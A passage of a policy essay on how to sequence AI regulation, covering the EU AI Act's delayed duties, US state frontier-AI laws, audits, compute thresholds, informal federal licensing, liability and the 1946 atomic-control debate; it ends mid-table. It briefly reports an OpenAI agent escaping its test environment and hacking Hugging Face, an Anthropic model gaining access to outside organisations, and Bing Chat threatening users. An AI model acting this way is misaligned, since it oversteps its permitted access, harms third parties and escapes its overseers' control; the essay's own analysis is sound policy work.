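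Sanders's case rests on urgency. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports a Senate speech in which Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban. Dewatripont and Roland's model can support this position if one accepts that superintelligence could do permanent damage. Gradualism is attractive in their model because a failed big bang is hard to reverse. But Congress could lift a mistaken pause, whereas it could not undo a catastrophe that happened while it was learning from a first step. Hellman's argument also supports Sanders's position, because AI companies may have more money and influence to resist a ban each year.

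Critics think the bill is much too broad. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would cover AI systems that already exist. If so, the pause would do harm from the first day, since people would lose tools they now use. The pause might also be hard to reverse if researchers and companies had moved abroad in the meantime, perhaps to places with weaker rules. The new department would also have to enforce its hardest rule before it had any experience, which is the premature load bearing that Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews warned about.

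Both sides could be right about the drawbacks they describe. The better choice depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen, which cannot be determined from the economics of reform. Smaller steps provide information that people should want if they think the danger is years away, but anyone who thinks it is close has good reason to reject them.

According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. This could be a retreat, or the sort of first step that Dewatripont and Roland recommend. A narrower ban would probably affect fewer products that people already use, so it should cause less disruption in the interim. It would also show whether inspectors can tell what a company's AI is doing inside its research department, which they would need to do to enforce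 the wider ban.

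## What happened when Europe set AI duties before the standards existed?

The European Union also put its AI rules into a single law with different start dates. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages until August 2027. Some stages needed far more preparation than others, which makes the Act useful for comparing sequences, although the stages also apply to different companies.

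| Rules | Original start | What they relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Definitions and guidelines | Began on time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | A code of practice, then enforcement powers a year later | Began on time |
| Duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 and August 2027 | Harmonised standards, assessment bodies and national authorities | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |

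The bans needed standards the least, because a company can comply by not doing what they prohibit, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect.

In 2026 the EU introduced a more complicated ban, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It includes general image generators that foreseeably produce such images because their makers have not taken adequate precautions. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Somebody has to decide how unlikely is sufficient, so a standard test would make even this ban easier to enforce.

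### Model duties first, powers a year later

Companies that develop general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that all of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

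These duties began without a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Independent experts wrote a code of practice instead, which the Commission published in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began. The code is a weaker substitute because following it gives no presumption of compliance, though companies may rely on it to show how they comply.

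The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely until then on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. Its AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The detailed procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

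The Commission used the powers almost at once. By early September it had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The power to demand information therefore seems useful, although it is too early to say whether the replies were better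 than the voluntary documents.

The European Commission had opened no formal case by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

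The main obstacle may now be legal. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Better standards or more staff would not settle this. Guidance on the research exemption might have helped, and the Commission had called it a priority in November 2025.

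### How the high-risk deadline moved

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are for sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring, education and biometric identification, or if they are safety components of products that already need independent approval, such as some medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

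The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical standards in 2023, while the Act was still a draft. The bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Many governments then missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cites missing standards, late national authorities and a shortage of designated assessment bodies, the organisations that check some systems before sale. It also cites a lack of guidance, which the Commission itself was largely responsible for providing. Nine months before the deadline, the Commission was still preparing twelve sets of guidelines, including one on which systems count as high-risk.

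The final amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Companies that had paid to prepare for August 2026 gained little from doing so, and others may have learned that waiting is to their advantage.

The sixteen-month delay will also leave more systems exempt from the duties after it ends. A company that puts a system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to an identical tool launched two months later.

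The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It did not assess the harm that high-risk systems might do in the meantime. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing in an impact assessment. That is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, soon replaced the central part of the proposal with an alternative.

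### From a readiness condition to fixed dates

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin only after it confirmed that companies had adequate support, such as standards, common specifications (which the Commission can write itself) or guidelines. Listed uses would then have six months and products twelve. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

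Parliament and the Council kept those two latest dates and dropped the condition. Parliament voted 569 to 45, and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* cites "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. The Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* also refers to legal certainty. The concern is reasonable, because under the Commission's plan a company making a hiring tool might have learned its deadline only six months ahead.

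Fixing the start at the latest dates gave certainty but ruled out starting earlier. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 2 December 2026, for example, the duties for listed uses would have begun on 2 June 2027, six months before the fixed date.

Businesses disagreed about making the duties conditional on standards. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) records that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for exactly the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council adopted. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to tie the duties to standards and official guidance. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The adoption of CCIA Europe's dates is weak evidence of its influence, since both were already in the Commission's proposal.

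### Who can game the start of a duty

A third option is to start a duty when AI systems reach a certain capability. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, asked major AI companies to commit to specific safety measures they would take if their systems proved to have specific dangerous abilities. A legislature could write a similar trigger into law. The table compares the options by who could manipulate them, and this comparison is mostly inference.

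| The duty starts | Who can game it | How |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Companies that oppose the duty | Neglect to prepare, then lobby for a delay because nobody is ready |
| When standards are ready | Standards committees, and the officials who judge readiness | Work slowly, or set the bar for "ready" too high or too low |
| When standards are ready, or on a latest date | The same people, then the opponents | Work slowly until the latest date is near, then lobby to move it |
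| When AI reaches a certain ability | The developers who build and test it | Test late, test badly or dispute the result |

Companies' own employees do much of the work on standards committees, so a pure readiness condition would let companies help decide when their own duties begin. The telecommunications companies' proposal had this weakness, since each month of delay in the standards would have postponed the duties by another month. The Commission's version limited the problem. For listed uses, delaying the standards past 2 June 2027 would not have postponed the duties any further, because the latest start date would have applied anyway. But this version also gave the Commission a temptation to declare companies ready on the basis of thin guidelines that it had written itself.

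Capability triggers suit dangers that grow with AI's abilities, because the duty takes effect when a model becomes dangerous, however fast AI improves. But governments would need reliable tests and access to unreleased models, or they would have to take the developer's word. The AI Act already has a cruder trigger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Computing use is easier to check than abilities, but the figure still comes from the developer, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

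A fixed date is probably the hardest of these to manipulate quietly, since moving it takes a public vote. Europe's experience suggests this offers only modest protection. A legislature could make the date more credible by deciding in advance what applies if the standards are late. The AI Act partly did this by letting the Commission write common specifications, but those were late too.

### A marking duty without a benchmark

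Parliament and the Council delayed another duty much less. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way machines can detect. They gave systems already on the market four extra months to comply and new systems none, though there was no agreed test of whether a mark is robust enough.

Nemecek and colleagues want shared benchmarks before enforceable mandates, but they do not object to passing the law first. They point out that the US Clean Air Act requires an agency to set pollution limits rather than setting them itself. They want a general duty first, then a benchmark, then a numerical threshold that regulators can enforce. For important uses such as elections and education, they propose that detectors find at least 90% of marked items after routine edits and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones.

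For now, the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content lets companies test their marks by their own methods. In one experiment reported by Nemecek and colleagues, a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text found Google's text watermark in 82% of marked passages, but in only 5% to 7% after a second AI model had paraphrased them. The lower rate would fall far short of the proposed threshold, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it breaks the current rule, which sets no threshold.

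The duty may still have had some effect. OpenAI had withheld an earlier text watermark, but in 2026 it deployed one that is either limited to the EU or optional. The timing suggests that the law influenced this decision. So while Nemecek and colleagues seem right that strict enforcement has to wait for a benchmark, the duty itself may not have to.

The one-year estimate for provisional benchmarks looks optimistic given the delays to the high-risk standards. But researchers have already built tests for watermarks, so the standards bodies would mainly have to choose among these and combine them.

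### Did missing standards cause the delay?

The official explanation is that the timetable failed because a prerequisite was missing, which is largely right for biometric systems. The Act lets a company check its own biometric system only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an officially designated body must check it. A company with no standard to follow and no designated body to go to would have had no lawful way to sell a new system.

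The amendment includes a stopgap for a similar problem with AI in products. For 18 months, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices under other EU laws may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin, so these bodies will need a proper designation by then.

For most other listed uses, such as hiring and education, a harmonised standard was much less essential. Companies check these systems themselves and can comply without one, though it costs more and they cannot be sure that a regulator will agree. The EU could have kept the August 2026 date for these uses and postponed only the rest. This would have been hard on small companies, and the duties might have gone unenforced in countries without a working authority. Still, the delay was broader than the missing prerequisites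 required.

The rival explanation is that the legal duty prompted people to write standards, and that lobbying caused the delay. CEN and CENELEC took on this work at the Commission's request, in preparation for the Act. In terms of the two-period test, the standard was much more likely to follow the duty than the duty was to follow the standard. Not every standard needed a European duty, since the International Organization for Standardization helped publish a general standard for managing AI in 2023 without one. But that standard covers how a company organises its work, and companies would have had less reason to agree on detailed requirements for particular products without a law coming.

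In July 2025, more than 40 European companies publicly lobbied for a two-year pause on both the model duties and the high-risk duties. The model duties still began on time a month later. Their code of practice was ready, but the standards for the high-risk duties were not, which supports the official explanation that the high-risk duties were delayed because of the missing standards. The comparison is imperfect, because the model duties fell on a few mostly American developers and nobody could enforce them for another year, while the high-risk duties would have fallen on many European businesses.

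The two explanations are compatible. Late standards made the August 2026 deadline difficult to meet, and lobbying may have made the delay longer and broader than necessary. Neither explains why some governments were slow to name authorities or why the Commission's guidelines were unfinished. These problems look more like premature load bearing, meaning that officials were given more work than they could finish in two years.

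Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing how quickly the standards committees produced drafts and held votes before and after the deadline moved. If the work slowed once the deadline was further away, the duty was probably driving it. If the pace stayed the same, the standards were probably just hard to write. Surveys could also show whether companies that needed no assessment body were ready in August 2026. If most were, the delay did little for them except postpone their duties.

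The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Its main duties begin in December 2027, the same month as the AI Act's duties for listed uses, and its standards are also running late. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide, none had received the necessary official citation by 30 July 2026. This suggests that European standards are slow in general, regardless of what AI companies want. If manufacturers comply with that law on time while some of its standards are still missing, it will be harder to argue that the AI Act's original date was impossible. If the AI standards are ready by mid-2027 and companies still ask for another postponement, missing standards will not be a good explanation for the request.

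## Which domestic AI rules depend on which others?

The EU postponed duties that relied on unfinished standards. American states have mostly started with duties that need no standard, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a serious incident. If they want to add audits and licences, they need to know which of the things they still lack are prerequisites and which would only help.

The table arranges the main measures as a chain, from the definition of who must comply to insurance against harm from AI. A need is rated strict if the later measure cannot work without the earlier one. The ratings are inferences from what each measure does.

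| Earlier measure | What it passes on | Later measure | How strict the need is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of who must comply | A list of companies and models | Every general duty | Strict |
| Disclosure | Claims that somebody can check | Audits and liability | Strict for an audit of whether a company keeps its own plan, otherwise helpful |
| Incident reports | Examples of what goes wrong | Test methods and insurance | Helpful |
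| Test methods | Repeatable measurements | Technical standards | Strict for a standard with a pass mark, otherwise helpful |
| Technical standards | A public definition of "good enough" | Audits and licences | Strict for certifying that a company meets a common standard, otherwise helpful |
| Qualified auditors | Findings that officials and insurers can rely on | Licences and insurance | Helpful, since officials can run their own tests |
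| Liability | A cost that companies want to cover | Liability insurance | Strict |

The more ambitious a measure is, the more it depends on disclosure, test methods or standards. A government can therefore sometimes adopt a modest version before a prerequisite is ready, as Illinois has done with audits.

### Where three states began

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York has no whistleblower protection. The reporting deadlines for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

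| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan due | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

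Across the three states, disclosure came before audits, but under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the duties to publish a safety plan and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028. During 2027, large developers in Illinois mainly have to register with the state, publish reports on new models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Auditors will still have earlier plans to consult, because California will have required similar ones for two years by then. But Illinois's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2029, too late to shape the first audits.

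California chose its order deliberately. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later rules to use. Developers would publish more about their systems, whistleblowers and outside testers would help check what they publish, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur in use. Those reports might show that an existing agency can already deal with a problem, or that it needs new powers. The group endorsed no bill, but Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says that SB 53's disclosure duties draw on the group's recommendations.

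Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the dilemma that SB 53 is meant to ease. A state that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They call the law a critical first step and say California must next strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

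The Illinois bill contains no comparable explanation for its 2028 date, and legislators had little time to debate one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and that the House passed the finished bill by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May. Perhaps legislators wanted to give auditors and companies time to prepare. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly does contain an argument about order, which is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become dangerous in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In New York, where the audit clause was removed during negotiations, the order seems to reflect bargaining more than any theory.

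### Evidence first, or rules first?

Newsom and other opponents of SB 1047 argued that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence, and that there was little evidence of the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government which waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may never get it, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

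Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. In their view, a poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 objectives for process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully achieved only one, a government AI institute, while the EU had achieved nine.

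This distinction is useful, but some process rules have prerequisites of their own. Independent risk assessments, for example, need competent assessors. Casper and colleagues also accept that disclosure could lead to stricter rules, but argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but a developer that expects the evidence to look bad still has a reason to fight even the lightest disclosure duty.

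Bommasani and colleagues count forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. So by mid-2025 the two groups largely agreed on what to do first. Neither group specifies how much evidence would justify the next step, such as a rule that stops a company from releasing a model. A state could therefore collect reports for years without taking that step. Legislators could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which findings would require them to vote on stricter rules.

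*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more explicit order. Governments should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build up their regulators and make the rules more specific over time. This order puts skilled overseers in place before detailed standards. It assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. If that is wrong, Schuett and colleagues would accept more specific rules from the start.

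This order spares governments from writing a standard for a technology they barely understand, but it requires capable officials early, when governments have the fewest. Illinois has adopted part of it, since companies there write their own safety plans, but auditors whom the companies choose and pay will do much of the close oversight.

### Models below the line

Rules that generate evidence do so only for the models they cover. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Illinois and California count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

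It may not need to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Those models, some of which advanced the frontier, therefore fall below that threshold even under the states' broad definition. One reply in the thread points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

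Under the Illinois law, a developer with one model above the line is a frontier developer, but many of its duties apply only to its models above the line. It must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and its safety plan must cover its frontier models. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving other models. A company with one model above the line and five below it could therefore comply fully without telling the state anything about the five, even if they had most of its users.

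Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to toughen it after the incident. The hack may have done more to change OpenAI's position than any report produced under the law.

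A lower threshold alone might not bring such an incident under the Illinois law. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. An AI system that broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone might fit none of these categories. The first link therefore depends on how the law defines an incident as well as how it defines a model.

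Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure the EU already uses to presume systemic risk. The investor David Sacks objects that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like the one in the state laws would address much of this objection. In Illinois, a developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about its frontier models and report incidents, but does not need a safety plan or an auditor.

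Even a lower threshold will go out of date. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that took 10^26 operations when a law passed could then be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25, so lowering the threshold tenfold would delay the problem by only about two years. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to provide ways to replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

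In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI to an agreed degree, which would make safety research a prerequisite for the next increase in capability. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Regulators would also have to take the developer's word for the figure or find a way to check it.

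Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules on the grounds that a mistake would, at worst, make some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. That is true of a threshold set too low, but if it is set too high, the government misses the evidence the law was supposed to produce, and may not notice. This suggests a low threshold for registration and incident reports, where including too many models does little harm. Licences can keep a product off the market, so there is a better case for delaying them until regulators can judge a model by what it can do.

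### Auditors without a standard

Auditors in Illinois can check a developer against its own plan without a public standard. For more ambitious audits, Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns particular systems. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

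Auditors can already do the least demanding kind of audit, but nobody has worked out how to do the most demanding kind, and even an excellent standard would not by itself make those audits possible. The claim that audits need standards is therefore too simple. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to work out the missing methods. That work could start now, without waiting for any law.

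Illinois has neither the accreditation programme nor the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues recommend. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but doesn't assign anyone to judge this. The developer will presumably judge it first, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement later. The law forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids developers to make payment depend on the audit's result. A developer could still choose the most lenient of several competent firms. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and suggest exploring ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

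Timing is another weakness because developers constantly change their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with automated monitoring. A yearly audit in Illinois could examine a company's management well and still reveal little about the model its customers are using that month.

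An assessment published in November 2026 shows that outside evaluation is possible without a law, but that publishing the evidence remains difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

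The Illinois law has a similar limit. Auditors may see unredacted documents, but developers may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The text appears to allow the same redactions when state officials ask to see the report. That may be tolerable for a disclosure law, but an agency deciding whether to license a model would need the evidence itself, or at least an auditor it had good reason to trust.

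### How long the chain takes

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it takes 12 months to develop test methods, 12 to turn them into a standard, 9 to accredit auditors and 6 to carry out the first audit. If the steps run one after another, they take 39 months. A government that accredits auditors while the standards body writes the standard can cut the total to 30 months (12 + 12 + 6).

If the two steps overlap, the final standard may differ from the draft the auditors trained on. In two cases in the table, they have to repeat some or all of their accreditation.

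| Plan | First audit ends | Age of the test methods by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in series | 39 months | 27 months |
| Accreditation alongside the standard | 30 months | 18 months |
| The same, but auditors repeat a third of it | 33 months | 21 months |
| The same, but auditors repeat all of it | 39 months | 27 months |
| Accredit auditors to check compliance with a company's plan only | 15 months | Not used |

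Even in the worst case, the overlapping plan takes no longer than the sequential one, though it costs more. Usually it is faster, and the test methods are more up to date when auditors first use them. The IMF's advice to start early on reforms that take a long time rests on the same reasoning.

In the overlapping plan, extra money would help if it sped up the work on test methods. Cutting that work from 12 months to 9 would bring the first audit forward by three months. Cutting accreditation from 9 months to 6 would save no time, because the auditors would still be waiting for the standard. But if accreditation took 15 months instead of 9, it would delay the first audit, which would then end after 33 months.

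Illinois allowed about 18 months between enacting its law and starting the audit duty. On these numbers, that is twice as long as accreditation takes, but too short to develop test methods and a standard, which together take 24 months. The state could therefore have qualified auditors by January 2028, but not a standard for them to apply. Real durations may be very different, and Europe's experience suggests that 12 months for a standard is optimistic.

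### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 the federal government went straight to the last step in the chain. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, which *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) called the strongest public model at the time. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

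An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis that treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems right, because a sensible company will seek approval first if the government can inspect a model before release and force the company to withdraw it afterwards.

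This case shows that a licence has few strict prerequisites. The government needed a legal power, which already existed, and the will to use it. It did not need a statutory definition of a frontier model, because it could act against a named company. It also did not need a published test, a standard or a private auditor. Officials acted within days, which was an advantage if the models were dangerous, because putting all of these in place first would have taken years.

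The missing links would have supplied the reasons for the decision. Without public criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal prevented harm, Anthropic fixed something in the 19 days before the models returned, or officials made a mistake. Other developers cannot tell what would lead to the same treatment. The lack of criteria also lets officials favour one company over another, whether or not they have done so.

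Early access could still help build the missing links. Officials who test models before release should learn which tests work, and could tell standards bodies and state regulators. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration was withholding information about the framework. Few others can learn from the tests while this continues.

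Informal licensing could raise or lower support for a statute. Developers that have experienced it may prefer a statute with clear limits, which Anthropic's draft federal bill would provide. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency that could stop a model under the bill, and only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. But Anthropic had already supported SB 53 in 2025, so the withdrawal of its models may not explain its interest in legislation. Officials, meanwhile, have less reason to want a statute if they can already do much the same thing without persuading a court.

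Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires audits at least as strict as the state's, although Congress could override the state.

### Liability and insurance

Liability depends on fewer other measures than statutory licensing would, because courts can already hear ordinary negligence claims. Courts would decide these cases better with a record of what each developer knew and what careful developers do. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the best.

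Legislatures have good reason to require those documents before increasing liability, or at the same time. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records can be used against them in court. In the American case of Grimshaw v. Ford, internal documents about a known risk helped the plaintiffs win. If a legislature raised damages for AI harms while leaving documentation voluntary, developers might record less about risks, and engineers and regulators would then know less. A duty to keep and disclose records would reduce this interim harm.

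Some legislators would instead limit liability in exchange for disclosure. Under another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that publishes a safety plan and meets certain other conditions would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Disclosure could have made liability work better, but under this bill it would partly replace it. A careless developer with a well-written plan might not have to pay for damage that an ordinary negligence claim would cover. This trade could still be worthwhile if it were the only way to get plans published, but SB 315 requires plans without offering this protection.

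Liability rules have to come before liability insurance, since a company will not pay to cover a cost it does not expect to bear. Insurers also need some idea of the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked regulators about excluding AI from their policies, and urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also suggest that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers could then insist on audits before any law required them, so the usual order can be reversed here too.

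For catastrophic harms, insurers probably need audits more than incident reports, because there are too few past losses to calculate a premium from. If an insurer thinks a developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss is between 0.1% and 5%, a premium that just covers the expected loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. If an audit narrows the chance to between 0.5% and 2%, the premium falls between $5 million and $20 million, and the two sides are much more likely to agree on a price. Without a credible audit, the insurer might charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one, or refuse to cover either.

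## Does verification have to come before an international agreement on AI?

A government can require a domestic developer to hand over documents, and fine it for refusing. It has no such power abroad, so states that agree to limit AI need another way to check each other's compliance. They could first develop ways to check chips, data centres and training runs, and agree limits once the checks work, or they could agree limits first and build the checks under the agreement. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over which should come first in controlling the atomic bomb.

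### The argument of 1946

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, about nine at the time.

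Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would sign a convention banning nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

Each order left one side exposed between the two steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the United States then found reasons to postpone the last stage, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and its chance to catch up. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether another country was building some. In the two-period test, this means each side doubted that the other would take the second step if it took the first.

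A UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to have the ban and the controls take effect together, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspectors could do. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The order may not have been the real obstacle. Stalin had begun an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and might not have stopped it whichever step came first. Arguing about order let each government reject the other's plan without rejecting disarmament, just as someone can respectably delay an audit by calling for standards first.

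### How later treaties dealt with it

| Treaty | What it limits | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
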